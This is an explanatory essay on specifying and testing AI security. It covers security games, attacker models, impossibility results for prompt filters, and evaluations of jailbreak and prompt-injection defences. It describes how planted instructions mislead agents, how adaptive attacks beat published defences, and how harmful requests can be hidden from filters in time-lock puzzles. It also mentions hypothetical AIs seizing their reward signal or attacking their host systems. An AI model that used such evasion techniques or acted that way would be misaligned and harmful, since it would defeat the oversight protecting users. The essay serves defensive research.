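Rogaway helped write OAE2, so he is not a neutral judge of OAE1. But anyone can confirm from the text of OAE1 that it fixes the block size and leaves out most message lengths. The teams behind a dozen entries relied on it anyway. Rogaway says it is hard to call a definition wrong once other people have built on it, because the criticism casts doubt on their work too. Practitioners were also ahead of the theory, as Netflix had already published a protocol that did nearly the same thing as OAE2.

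### A security game for AI systems

Villa and colleagues follow the same order for AI. Their syntax has two phases. The first is learning, which takes place in r rounds that can stand for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In each round, the algorithm GENERATE_DATA picks a corpus from a huge source representing all available data, and LEARN uses the corpus to update the model. In the second phase, INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result.

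A predicate φ (phi) takes the prompt, the context and the result, and returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise.

A game without an attacker defines correct behaviour. The game first trains the model. An efficient algorithm that can read the source but does not receive the model then picks a prompt and a context, and INFER produces a result. The system is *p-complete* if, for every such algorithm, φ accepts the result with probability at least p.

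The security game puts an attacker into this procedure, with flags that set what the attacker can see and change. The attacker chooses the prompt at the end and wins if φ rejects the result, unless a second predicate ψ (psi) marks the win as trivial. Villa and colleagues give the example of an attacker who controls the training data in every round, teaches the model that elephants can fly, and then asks whether they can. The wrong answer shows only that the model learns from its data. ψ therefore takes the record of the whole game as input, including what the attacker changed in the training data. Villa and colleagues don't say exactly which wins ψ should mark as trivial.

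If the attacker leaves the training data alone, ψ never applies, which seems too simple. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a user who types out a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The model then produces harmful text, but the user learns nothing. In the game of Villa and colleagues, this output can be allowed only if φ accepts harmful text that was already in the prompt.

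Since the system sometimes fails without any attack, the attacker gets credit only for additional failures:

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

Suppose a system is 0.98-complete, and an attacker forces a violation in 15% of runs. The baseline is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, so the attacker's advantage is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. The system is ε-secure against a class of attackers if no attacker in the class has an advantage above ε.

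This subtraction can make a bad system look better than it is. If a system is only 0.85-complete, an attacker who succeeds in 15% of runs has an advantage of zero. Anyone who publishes ε should therefore publish p with it.

Completeness must hold for every efficient way of choosing questions, including hostile ones. Villa and colleagues point out that their completeness game is the security game for an attacker who chooses the prompt and context but has no access to the model. Such an attacker can win at most 1 − p of the time against a p-complete system, so by definition their advantage is never above zero. If the attacker in the example reached 15% with prompts written in advance, the system was never 0.98-complete. Most readers would probably take p to mean the success rate on honest users' questions, and a specification that defined it that way would be easier to measure.

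Checking can also reveal that a property is too strong. Villa and colleagues examine a common privacy property for training data. The attacker picks all the training examples but one, offers two candidates for the last, and sees the trained model. The property holds if the attacker can hardly tell which candidate the developer used. Now take a classifier that learns from n labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and swap the labels one at a time. No single swap can change the classifier's answers much, since the attacker would notice. But after n swaps every cat has the label "dog", and a working classifier should give the opposite answers. If the attacker guesses the candidate correctly with probability at most ½ + ε, it follows that

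Pr[classifier is right] ≤ ½ + nε

With a million pictures and an ε of one in a billion, the classifier is right at most 50.1% of the time. Villa and colleagues conclude that this kind of confidentiality conflicts with usefulness, but the conflict depends on how small ε has to be. If ε is one in a thousand instead, the bound is far above 100% and rules nothing out. Cryptographers usually require a negligible ε, but requiring it here makes the property useless.

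### Splitting the property in two

φ covers several things at once, and it would be easier to build and test a system for each of them separately. Villa and colleagues write φ as φ₁ ∧ φ₂, which holds when both parts hold. One system proposes answers that should satisfy φ₂, say helpfulness. A second system judges whether each proposal satisfies φ₁, say harmlessness. If the judge accepts, the user gets the answer, and otherwise the user gets an empty result. Villa and colleagues call the two systems "creative" and "boring".

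Their theorem states that if both systems are complete and secure, then so is the combination. If the judge is p₁-complete and the proposer p₂-complete, the combination is p-complete with

p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

In the proof sketch, the combination gives a bad result only if the proposer or the judge fails, so its failure rate is at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂). Two systems at 0.98 therefore guarantee 0.96 for the combination, but the bound guarantees nothing if both are at 0.5. Attack rates add in the same way. If each system is 0.98-complete and gives an attacker an advantage of at most 0.01, the attacker beats each system at most 0.02 + 0.01 = 3% of the time, and the combination at most 6% of the time.

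The theorem assumes that the judge withstands the same kind of attacker as the proposer. This is a strong assumption if the judge is another language model, and Villa and colleagues themselves criticise a published design for relying on one language model to guard another. They also expect that the judge must be about as complex as the system it judges.

The proof has a gap where the judge rejects an answer. Suppose the proposer's answers are always helpful and always harmful, and the judge never makes a mistake. Both do their jobs perfectly, so the formula gives p = 1, but the judge rejects every answer and the user gets nothing. The theorem holds here only if φ accepts an empty result. If φ always accepts one, a system that never answers anybody is also complete, though the correctness requirement should have excluded it. φ can't use the rejected answer to distinguish the two cases, because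 its input is only the final result. One repair would be to also assume that the proposer's answers are usually harmless when nobody attacks.

### Whether anybody can define "harmful"

The game relies on φ for its hardest part, and Villa and colleagues state that φ cannot be implemented. Cryptographers can run the chosen-plaintext game on a laptop because the program that tossed the coin can check whether the attacker guessed correctly. Nobody can run the AI game this way, so theorems about φ may still be true, but nobody can compute an advantage from them.

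In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked an audience of alignment researchers what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Carlini did not know the answer. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers at least have a clear objective, which is for the classifier to give the picture its original label. By Carlini's count, they wrote over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress. Carlini expected the situation to be worse for language models, with researchers claiming robustness they could not define.

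Goldwasser, who co-wrote the 1982 definition of secure encryption, has similar doubts about defining alignment as agreement with human values, which she says "seem to be a moving target" in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). A forum post, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, jokes that almost no one working on the alignment of artificial general intelligence says the field should sit down and write a specification.

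In practice, researchers replace φ with a test they can run. Rando and colleagues describe how early studies searched the model's answer for certain phrases, and later ones asked another language model to judge whether the answer was harmful. The second method is circular, because it leaves "harmful" undefined and relies on another model to apply it. A developer could build the same judge into the defence and block whatever it flags, which would give the defence a perfect score. Human judges can also be unreliable, since somebody without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

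In the earlier example, a judge that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers would report violations in 12.85% of attacked runs and 2.58% of ordinary ones, so the measured advantage would be about 0.10 instead of 0.13. If these error rates were stable, we could correct for them. But Rando and colleagues note that attacks can also fool the judge, and an attack that does so will look less successful than it was.

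Rando and colleagues argue that the same harmful knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that a person can assemble it from several answers that are each harmless. A predicate that looks at one answer at a time would accept all of them. They are responding to the argument that preventing harmful output is easier to define than classifying images, because the right label depends on the picture, while a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context.

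### Properties that people can check

The objection is convincing for "harmful" in general, but much less so for narrower properties. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring one kind of harm at a time. A program can detect slurs far more reliably than it can detect harm in general. Benchmarks that mix several kinds of harm also make it hard to tell bad defences from different design choices. Some count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although the developers of some models never tried to prevent it.

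Schwinn and colleagues also suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. This makes a violation exact, because the key either appears in the output or does not. Researchers know that some input releases the key, so an attack that fails to find one must have been too weak. With an ordinary model, they can't tell whether an attack failed because it was weak or because the defence was strong.

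They acknowledge the main drawback, that success on a simple problem may be weak evidence of safety against real threats. Defences for image classifiers did well against the small pixel changes that researchers had agreed to study, then failed against changes in colour or weather. Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined sub-problems, but treat solving them as a minimum requirement. If a model can't keep a key secret in a toy experiment, nobody should trust it with anything more complicated, but a model that does keep it secret may still be unsafe.

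Another approach specifies what a system does rather than what its words mean. For example, a program can check the property "The assistant never sends text from a confidential email to an address outside the company." Villa and colleagues survey several systems that take this approach. FIDES labels every piece of data an agent handles by confidentiality and trustworthiness, and blocks any action that would break a fixed rule about those labels. Progent lets users write rules about which tools an agent may call and under what conditions.

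For a developer of AI agents, this is probably the best place to start, but it has limits. Progent's rules don't cover harmful text, and people make mistakes when they write them by hand. It is unclear how often FIDES stops an agent from finishing a legitimate task. If a system checks each action separately, an agent can reach a forbidden result through a series of permitted steps. Somebody also has to decide which emails are confidential, which Villa and colleagues observe is a classification problem for AI. Still, a company can decide this once, in advance, and an attacker who later talks to the model can't change that decision.

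Goldwasser and Micali avoided a similar difficulty in 1982 by protecting every easily computed fact about a message, so nobody had to judge what the message meant. This is a reason for caution about RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence. The nonprofit's founders say they have already turned murky concepts into precise definitions, in cryptography and elsewhere, and now want to do the same for AI safety. They may well succeed with properties that don't depend on meaning, but harm usually depends on it.

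A specification can also avoid the word "harmful" by comparing a system with others. In the talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai describes a way to combine several models so that, if most of them are good, the combination has a safety guarantee that depends only on the good ones. The combination sometimes declines to answer. The method doesn't require a definition of unsafe output, but it does require good models, and Kalai has no answer for how to get them.

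For everything else, developers have to rely on written behaviour specifications. In constitutional AI, a method that Villa and colleagues discuss, the developer writes a list of principles, and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers during training. Villa and colleagues accept that helpfulness and harmlessness are relative to the developer's objectives, so such a document can stand in for φ even if other people would have written it differently. It is a poor substitute if readers disagree about what it forbids, but the developer can measure that disagreement before testing the model, by having several people independently apply the document to the same answers. The developer can then report p and an advantage for each rule they nearly always agree about, and should rewrite any rule they often disagree about before measuring either.

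## Choosing the attacker's powers and the assumptions

A specification might require that an assistant never send text from a confidential email to an address outside the company. A program can check this property, but whether the assistant has it depends on who is attacking. It might withstand an employee who types requests but fail against a stranger who hides instructions in an email. It might fail even more often against someone who has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The specification must list which of these attackers it covers and its other assumptions.

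### The choices to make

An attacker can reach an AI system through its training data, its weights, the prompt, or the other text the model reads while it works, such as emails, web pages and tool documentation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use it, so whoever writes the documentation can influence what the agent does.

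The attacker should normally know how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs's principle. The order of moves also matters. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a defender who moves after the attacker has a large advantage, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a new model on them. A spam filter can improve in this way, but a developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and attackers can study them for as long as they like.

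The attacker's budget includes money, time, skill and computing power, and a specification should state the number of attempts separately. If one attempt in fifty succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, after 50 attempts, and 87% after 100. Villa and colleagues suggest that about 50 prompts make success almost certain, but 50 is only the average number needed. If the developer closes an account after three attempts, the chance of success is 6% per account, though the attacker may be able to open another one.

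Attackers' goals differ too. An attacker who wants a face-recognition system to misidentify them has an easier job than one who wants it to mistake them for a particular manager.

It is less obvious whether the AI system itself should count as an attacker. Villa and colleagues exclude it because they define security as protection against malicious actors other than the model. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* argues that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes well, but that its designers should scrutinise their work much as cryptographers do, because a system that optimises hard for an objective will tend to find flaws in that objective. The essay's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control the signal. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control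 of it. AIXI would then be following its formula, which selects whatever actions bring the most reward.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends threat models in which an AI system attacks the computers that host it. The experts consulted for the paper ranked this fifth among all the proposals for cost-effectiveness. A specification that covers such an attacker has to list different powers, such as the tools and passwords the system holds and how much it can find out about the people and programs monitoring it.

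### Four flags

The security game of Villa and colleagues records the attacker's powers as a set of flags:

- *inject_infer*: the attacker chooses the context, meaning whatever the model reads besides the prompt.
- *black_box*: the attacker can query the finished model before making the real attempt.
- *see_model*: the attacker can read the model itself.
- *inject_learn*: the attacker can replace the training data in a given round.

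The attacker always chooses the final prompt. Because the definition covers every efficient attacker, it also covers those who know the system's design.

Suppose the email assistant is 0.98-complete, meaning it fails at most 2% of the time without an attack. The table uses invented success rates to show how the claim changes as we add one flag at a time.

| Flags | What the attacker can do | Best attack succeeds | Advantage |
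|---|---|---|---|
| inject_infer | Write the request and the emails without ever having used the assistant | 2% | 0 |
| + black_box | Practise on the assistant first | 6% | 0.04 |
| + see_model | Study the weights as well | 40% | 0.38 |
| + inject_learn | Alter the training data as well | 70% | 0.68 |

For the same assistant, a developer's claim that no attacker has an advantage above 0.04 is true in the second row and false in the third, so the claim is meaningful only if the flags are stated with it. The first row is the completeness game, so reporting an advantage of zero there only repeats the 0.98. In the last row, the result also depends on which wins the specification excludes as trivial. The game has a separate *inject_learn* flag for each round of training, so a developer can make a claim about tampering with the fine-tuning data without making one about the pretraining data.

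None of the flags limits the number of queries, and Villa and colleagues don't model attackers with partial knowledge of the system's internals. Since the attacker always writes the prompt, the flags also can't describe an honest user with one hostile email in their inbox. An assistant that is secure in the game protects this user too, but a developer who can protect only this kind of user can't state that weaker claim with the flags.

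### Small changes to images

Researchers have studied one attacker model for over a decade. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label. In the attacker model that grew out of this work, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture x with the correct label y, and looks for a small change δ (delta) that makes the classifier's error as large as possible:

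maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Here ε is the limit on that size, not the attacker's advantage. The best-known benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as horse and truck, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still labels correctly after the attack.

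According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who proposed this problem meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to others. Scoring is easy because an almost identical picture of a horse should still show a horse, so nobody has to label the altered pictures.

By 2018 many papers presented this work as a way to secure real systems. Gilmer and colleagues, who included one of the researchers behind the toy problem, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling case. Somebody who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. A pirate who streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. The size of δ is also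 a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a picture by one pixel is hardly visible but counts as a large change.

They also tested the best defence of the time for pictures of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its own threat model. When they altered only the background and left the digit legible, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. When they drew a line across the digit at random, they typically needed about six tries to cause an error. Both attacks fell outside the threat model, so they did not refute the designers' claim, but they showed that it was of little use against an attacker who only needs the digit to stay readable.

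If a classifier sometimes mislabels ordinary pictures, an attacker can succeed without altering any, by submitting them until one is mislabelled. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary pictures. Whether such a defence is worth having depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a hardened classifier was preferable to an ordinary one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

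Progress under the original rules has been slow. In 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues) raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 74%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, all from 2024 or earlier. The most robust one correctly labels 75.28% of attacked pictures and 93.6% of unaltered ones, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right. On average, the 98 models trail that classifier by 12 percentage points on unaltered pictures.

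Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes and extrapolated from the results to predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They predict that reaching this level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. They also showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best classifier, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. In about one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The study was small, but it suggests that the scoring rule is wrong for these pictures and that a specification should exclude them as trivial wins.

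This attacker model is therefore too weak, because it leaves out most of what real attackers do, and also too strong, because it counts some attacks as successful that no classifier could prevent while labeling pictures the way people do.

### Attackers nobody can withstand

An attacker model that is too strong can also make a system useless. In Villa and colleagues' result about training data, for example, a classifier that hides each training example well enough can't tell cats from dogs.

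That result requires the attacker to choose every training example but one, which few real attackers can do. Without this power, an attacker can't build the partly relabelled training sets that the proof needs, so the proof doesn't apply to them. The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm treats the names "cat" and "dog" as interchangeable, which suits a simple classifier better than a language model already trained on text that uses those words.

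Villa and colleagues prefer to narrow what counts as confidential. A developer can identify the private data and then remove it before training, handle it differently during training, or forbid the model to reveal it.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that screen prompts before they reach a model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a way to generate prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

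The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The standard puzzle asks for the remainder of

r^(2ᵗ)

after division by n, the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a short cut, while everybody else has to square a number t times in a row. In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices behind an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve it, but the filter doesn't.

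The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter cannot inspect the model's internals, and that the filter runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend the speed assumption by asking why anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model would still use the model. The theorem also relies on a model built specifically to find hidden puzzles and follow the instructions in them. Two further theorems cover every polynomial-time filter, including slow ones, but they require the model and the attacker to cooperate through cryptographic keys.

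Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, even when the filter has more time than the model. Their proof gives neither the model nor the filter access to the function that decides what is harmful. Villa and colleagues object that the model is in effect sending secret messages to this function, and that such a model would fail their completeness requirement anyway. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build wherever harm is easy to recognise.

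Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This goes further than their theorems, which show that no filter of the stated kind works for every possible model, including models built to defeat it. A filter might still work well for a particular chatbot. They accept that their models may look contrived, but reply that contrived flaws have often turned into real ones, and cite the theft of over 60 million dollars from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Chosen-ciphertext attacks also seemed contrived before they became practical, so the warning deserves some weight. Anyone who specifies a prompt filter that uses little compute should at least state the assumption that the attacker did not build or train the model. Without that assumption, they will need a slower filter or one that can inspect the model, and the theorems don't show that either would be enough.

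### Attackers worth testing against

Many researchers study jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. ICML's *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a 2025 workshop talk, argues that too much of this work concerns worst-case attackers who use advanced optimisation methods. People can easily write jailbreaks by hand, and many do it over several turns of conversation, which researchers have mostly ignored. Early work on hijacking agents also tended to specify the wrong threat model, according to the abstract. Christodorescu and colleagues describe 11 real attacks on agents and stress that the attackers did not need sophisticated tools.

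A defence that stops the strongest attacker also stops everyone else only if the strongest attacker has all the powers of the others. This condition applies even if we follow Rogaway in preferring generous attacker models. An optimisation program limited to one message has more computing power than a patient person, but it can't hold a conversation. A model that resists the program may still fail against the person on the tenth turn.

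Gilmer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing an attacker model for security name at least one real system to which it applies. Gekker and colleagues call for standards for red-teaming calibrated to particular adversaries, which their experts ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three members of the Gekker team disclose that they work for a company that sells red-teaming, but the idea is still sensible. The developer of the email assistant could test it separately against a curious employee with a free afternoon, a fraudster who can send a thousand emails, and an insider with a copy of the weights. A buyer would learn more from these three success rates than from one figure for an unspecified attacker.

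### What could replace a hard problem

Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what could replace a hard problem, such as factoring, in a security proof for AI agents.

Security engineers usually rely on a trusted computing base, a part of the system that the attacker cannot influence. For example, a processor can mark a region of memory as data and then never execute anything stored there. In an agent, the model often becomes part of this trusted base, although its behaviour is only probabilistic. If it blocks forbidden actions 99% of the time, attackers can look for the other 1%. Running the same check three times does not reduce the failure rate to one in a million, because an attacker will choose inputs that fool the check every time.

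The assumption that a model resists attack is also a poor one, because it has to be made again for every new model. Mathematicians have worked on the same factoring problem for decades, and each failure to find a fast method adds to the evidence that it is hard. When a developer retrains a model, however, much of the earlier evidence about its behaviour no longer applies. Ball and colleagues do start from a credible hardness assumption, but they use it to prove that a defence fails.

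Some designers base their guarantee on ordinary software working correctly, rather than on an assumption about the model. In CaMeL, which Christodorescu and colleagues describe, the system turns the user's request into a program, and a special interpreter prevents emails or web pages from changing the program's steps. The guarantee doesn't cover everything the agent produces. A hostile email can still distort a summary of the inbox, since a summary has to reflect what the emails say. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it "challenging—perhaps impossible" to build provable defences on top of a trusted component that is only probabilistic.

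### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the proof on a description of the world. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. (The paper's "safety specification" corresponds to the property alone.) The world model has the same role as the hardness assumption, because the proof guarantees nothing if the world model is wrong.

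Assuming that a world model is accurate is much riskier than assuming that factoring is hard, which is a single precise statement. A model of a hospital or a city contains a huge number of factual claims, and an error in any of them could matter. An AI system that searches for plans the model rates as good will also tend to find the model's errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that learn from data, describes how errors can build up over long predictions and how optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

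Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the world model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. A verifier that used the same world model would certify the path as safe. They therefore argue that accurate predictions alone don't show that a system is safe. Some world models keep only the information that helps with the system's task, and may drop facts that matter only for safety.

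The assumptions behind a world model depend on how it was built. Wang and colleagues note that a physics-based simulator can come with explicit conditions for its validity, whereas a learned simulator also relies on its training data and on how well it generalises. The approach therefore looks most promising for systems that people already understand well enough to write down. One priority in Gekker and colleagues' agenda is to prove that an AI system cannot take specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out without permission. Such a proof needs a model of some computers and a network, which is far easier to write than a model of a city.

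In 2025, Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, and colleagues suggested that a "Scientist AI", which explains the world but pursues no goals of its own, could check the actions of other AI systems. Ball and colleagues object that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it guards, a point Bengio and colleagues accept. Ball and colleagues also ask why anyone who had such a guardrail would still use the untrusted system. Their objection is weaker if the guardrail is slow and checks only the few actions that could do serious harm.

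Anyone who publishes a proof of this kind should state its assumptions openly, as was done in the 2011 proof for TLS. A list of these claims about the world would let engineers test them one by one.

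## Testing a specification by attack

Testers usually attack a system to see whether it meets its specification, using the powers the specification grants to attackers. They can also test the specification itself, by looking for a plainly unsafe system that would meet it. For example, the email assistant's specification forbids it to send outsiders text from confidential emails, but an assistant that paraphrased those emails for outsiders would still comply. Testers could attack the real assistant for months without noticing this problem, because they would count only copied text as a violation.

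### Setting up the tests

Testers should settle the same five questions before they start either test.

| Question | Does the system meet the specification? | Could an unsafe system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | People or programs with no stake in the result | People who did not write the specification |
| With what access and budget? | The powers the specification grants, with a stated limit on attempts, time and money | The text of the specification and time to think |
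| What counts as success? | Breaking the property more often than the bound allows | A described system that keeps every rule and is still unacceptable |
| Who judges? | A program if the property is exact, otherwise several people working separately | Several people, who check both that the case keeps the rules and that the outcome is bad |
| What do the testers publish? | Attempts, successes, approaches that failed, and what the attackers knew | The case, the rules it keeps, and how far the judges agreed |

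If testers don't decide in advance what counts as success, they can call almost any odd output a violation. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, describe an assistant that sorts a company's security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in a document the assistant later reads, causing it to mark a serious incident as minor. Nobody has broken into a computer, so a conventional security test would find nothing wrong. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count this as a successful attack because the attacker could feasibly cause the behaviour under a stated threat model, and it defeated the assistant's purpose. Their conditions exclude ordinary mistakes, which belong in the baseline failure rate. They also want reports to state how often an attack works, since a model may respond differently the next time.

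### Image classifiers

Designers of defences have a poor record of testing their own work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single machine-learning conference. The designers had claimed, without proof, that these defences withstood attackers who could read the whole model and make small changes to a picture. Seven of the defences seemed strong because they disrupted the signal that standard attack programs follow, so the programs failed to find altered pictures that would still have fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues got past six of the seven completely and one partly.

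"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested defences for image classifiers under the threat model stated in each defence's paper, so its seven successful attacks showed that the original claims were false. A classifier trained on attacked pictures, the better of the two remaining defences, still labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly, which did not contradict its designers' claims.

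Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test is too weak. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should succeed every time, and an attacker who can read the model should do at least as well as one who can't. If either check fails, the testers should improve the attack before concluding that the defence works. The second check works just as well for language models.

Designers responded by testing against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences that illustrated different ideas, and got past every one. Many designers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to suit their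 own.

Tramèr and colleagues reported their tests in a way worth copying. They published results for every defence they selected, so readers know they didn't leave out the ones that held. They contacted the designers beforehand, and all but one team replied and agreed that the attacks worked. They also released their code and described their reasoning from the first reading of each paper, including ideas that failed. A designer can learn more from that than from a single successful attack.

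### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers then repeated many of these mistakes with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model reads while working for a user.

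| Type of defence | Number tested | How it works | Share of test cases in which attackers succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3 | Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | 95% or more |
| Training | 3 | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | 4 | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% for one, 90% or more for the others |
| Secret knowledge | 2 | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 95% for one, every case for the other |

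The tests used four kinds of attacker: a program that reads the model's internals, a language model trained to write attacks, a program that gradually improves a pool of attempts, and people. For each defence, the researchers picked whichever they expected to work best. Because the attacker varied, the percentages don't rank the defences. They also don't give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, since the program that improved its attempts could make up to 800 on each test case.

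A fixed list of attacks can be misleading, as the results for GPT-5 Mini show. A standard attack from a public benchmark never worked on this model, with or without a defence, but the adaptive program succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence.

Some filters also prevented models from completing many ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the benchmark's tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either of two filters.

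Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the program attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and newer models may well do better.

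The team was right to check its attacks by hand. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repetition, and the higher score did not indicate whether the defence was strong.

This record doesn't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues didn't test CaMeL and similar systems, in which untrusted text can't change the plan, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded 4.2% of the time against a defence enforced outside the model, and 2.6% once they adapted to it. The sample size was only three, so the difference means little, but there was no sign of the sharp rise in successful attacks that adaptation usually brings.

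### What failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make n independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt really succeeds with probability q, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that we can't reject at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 failures, the success rate is therefore probably no higher than about 0.1%. That sounds reassuring, but an attacker with 1,000 independent tries at that rate succeeds at least once with probability

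1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The 63% figure is an upper bound from the test, and the true rate may be much lower, or even zero. To hold the attacker's chance over 1,000 tries to 1%, testers would need to show that the success rate per try is at most about one in 100,000, which takes roughly 300,000 attempts without a success. Showing that an attacker with a thousand messages has less than a one-in-a-million chance would take about three billion. Testing on that scale is impractical, which is one reason cryptographers want proofs.

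In one of the contest's challenges, only 0.2% of attempts against GPT-5 Mini succeeded. A tester who made 300 independent attempts at that rate would have a 55% chance of finding no successful attack, and might then declare the system safe.

Small samples also make it hard to compare systems. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded in at most 1% of cases on the first turn, but in 8.3% to 19.0% when they had 15 rounds to adapt. In one scenario, they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 36% to 80%) and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4 (1% to 30%). Opus is probably weaker in that scenario, but the gap could be small or very large. Across all the scenarios, the two models did about equally well.

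The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they seldom are. If 3,000 prompts are variations on ten ideas, and variations on one idea nearly always fail together, the testers have made only about ten independent attempts. Ten failed attempts put an upper bound of only 26% on the success rate. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive program attacked nine set-ups meant to protect secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the upper bound would be 0.02%. But the program used the results of earlier attacks to build new ones, so the real bound is higher by an unknown amount.

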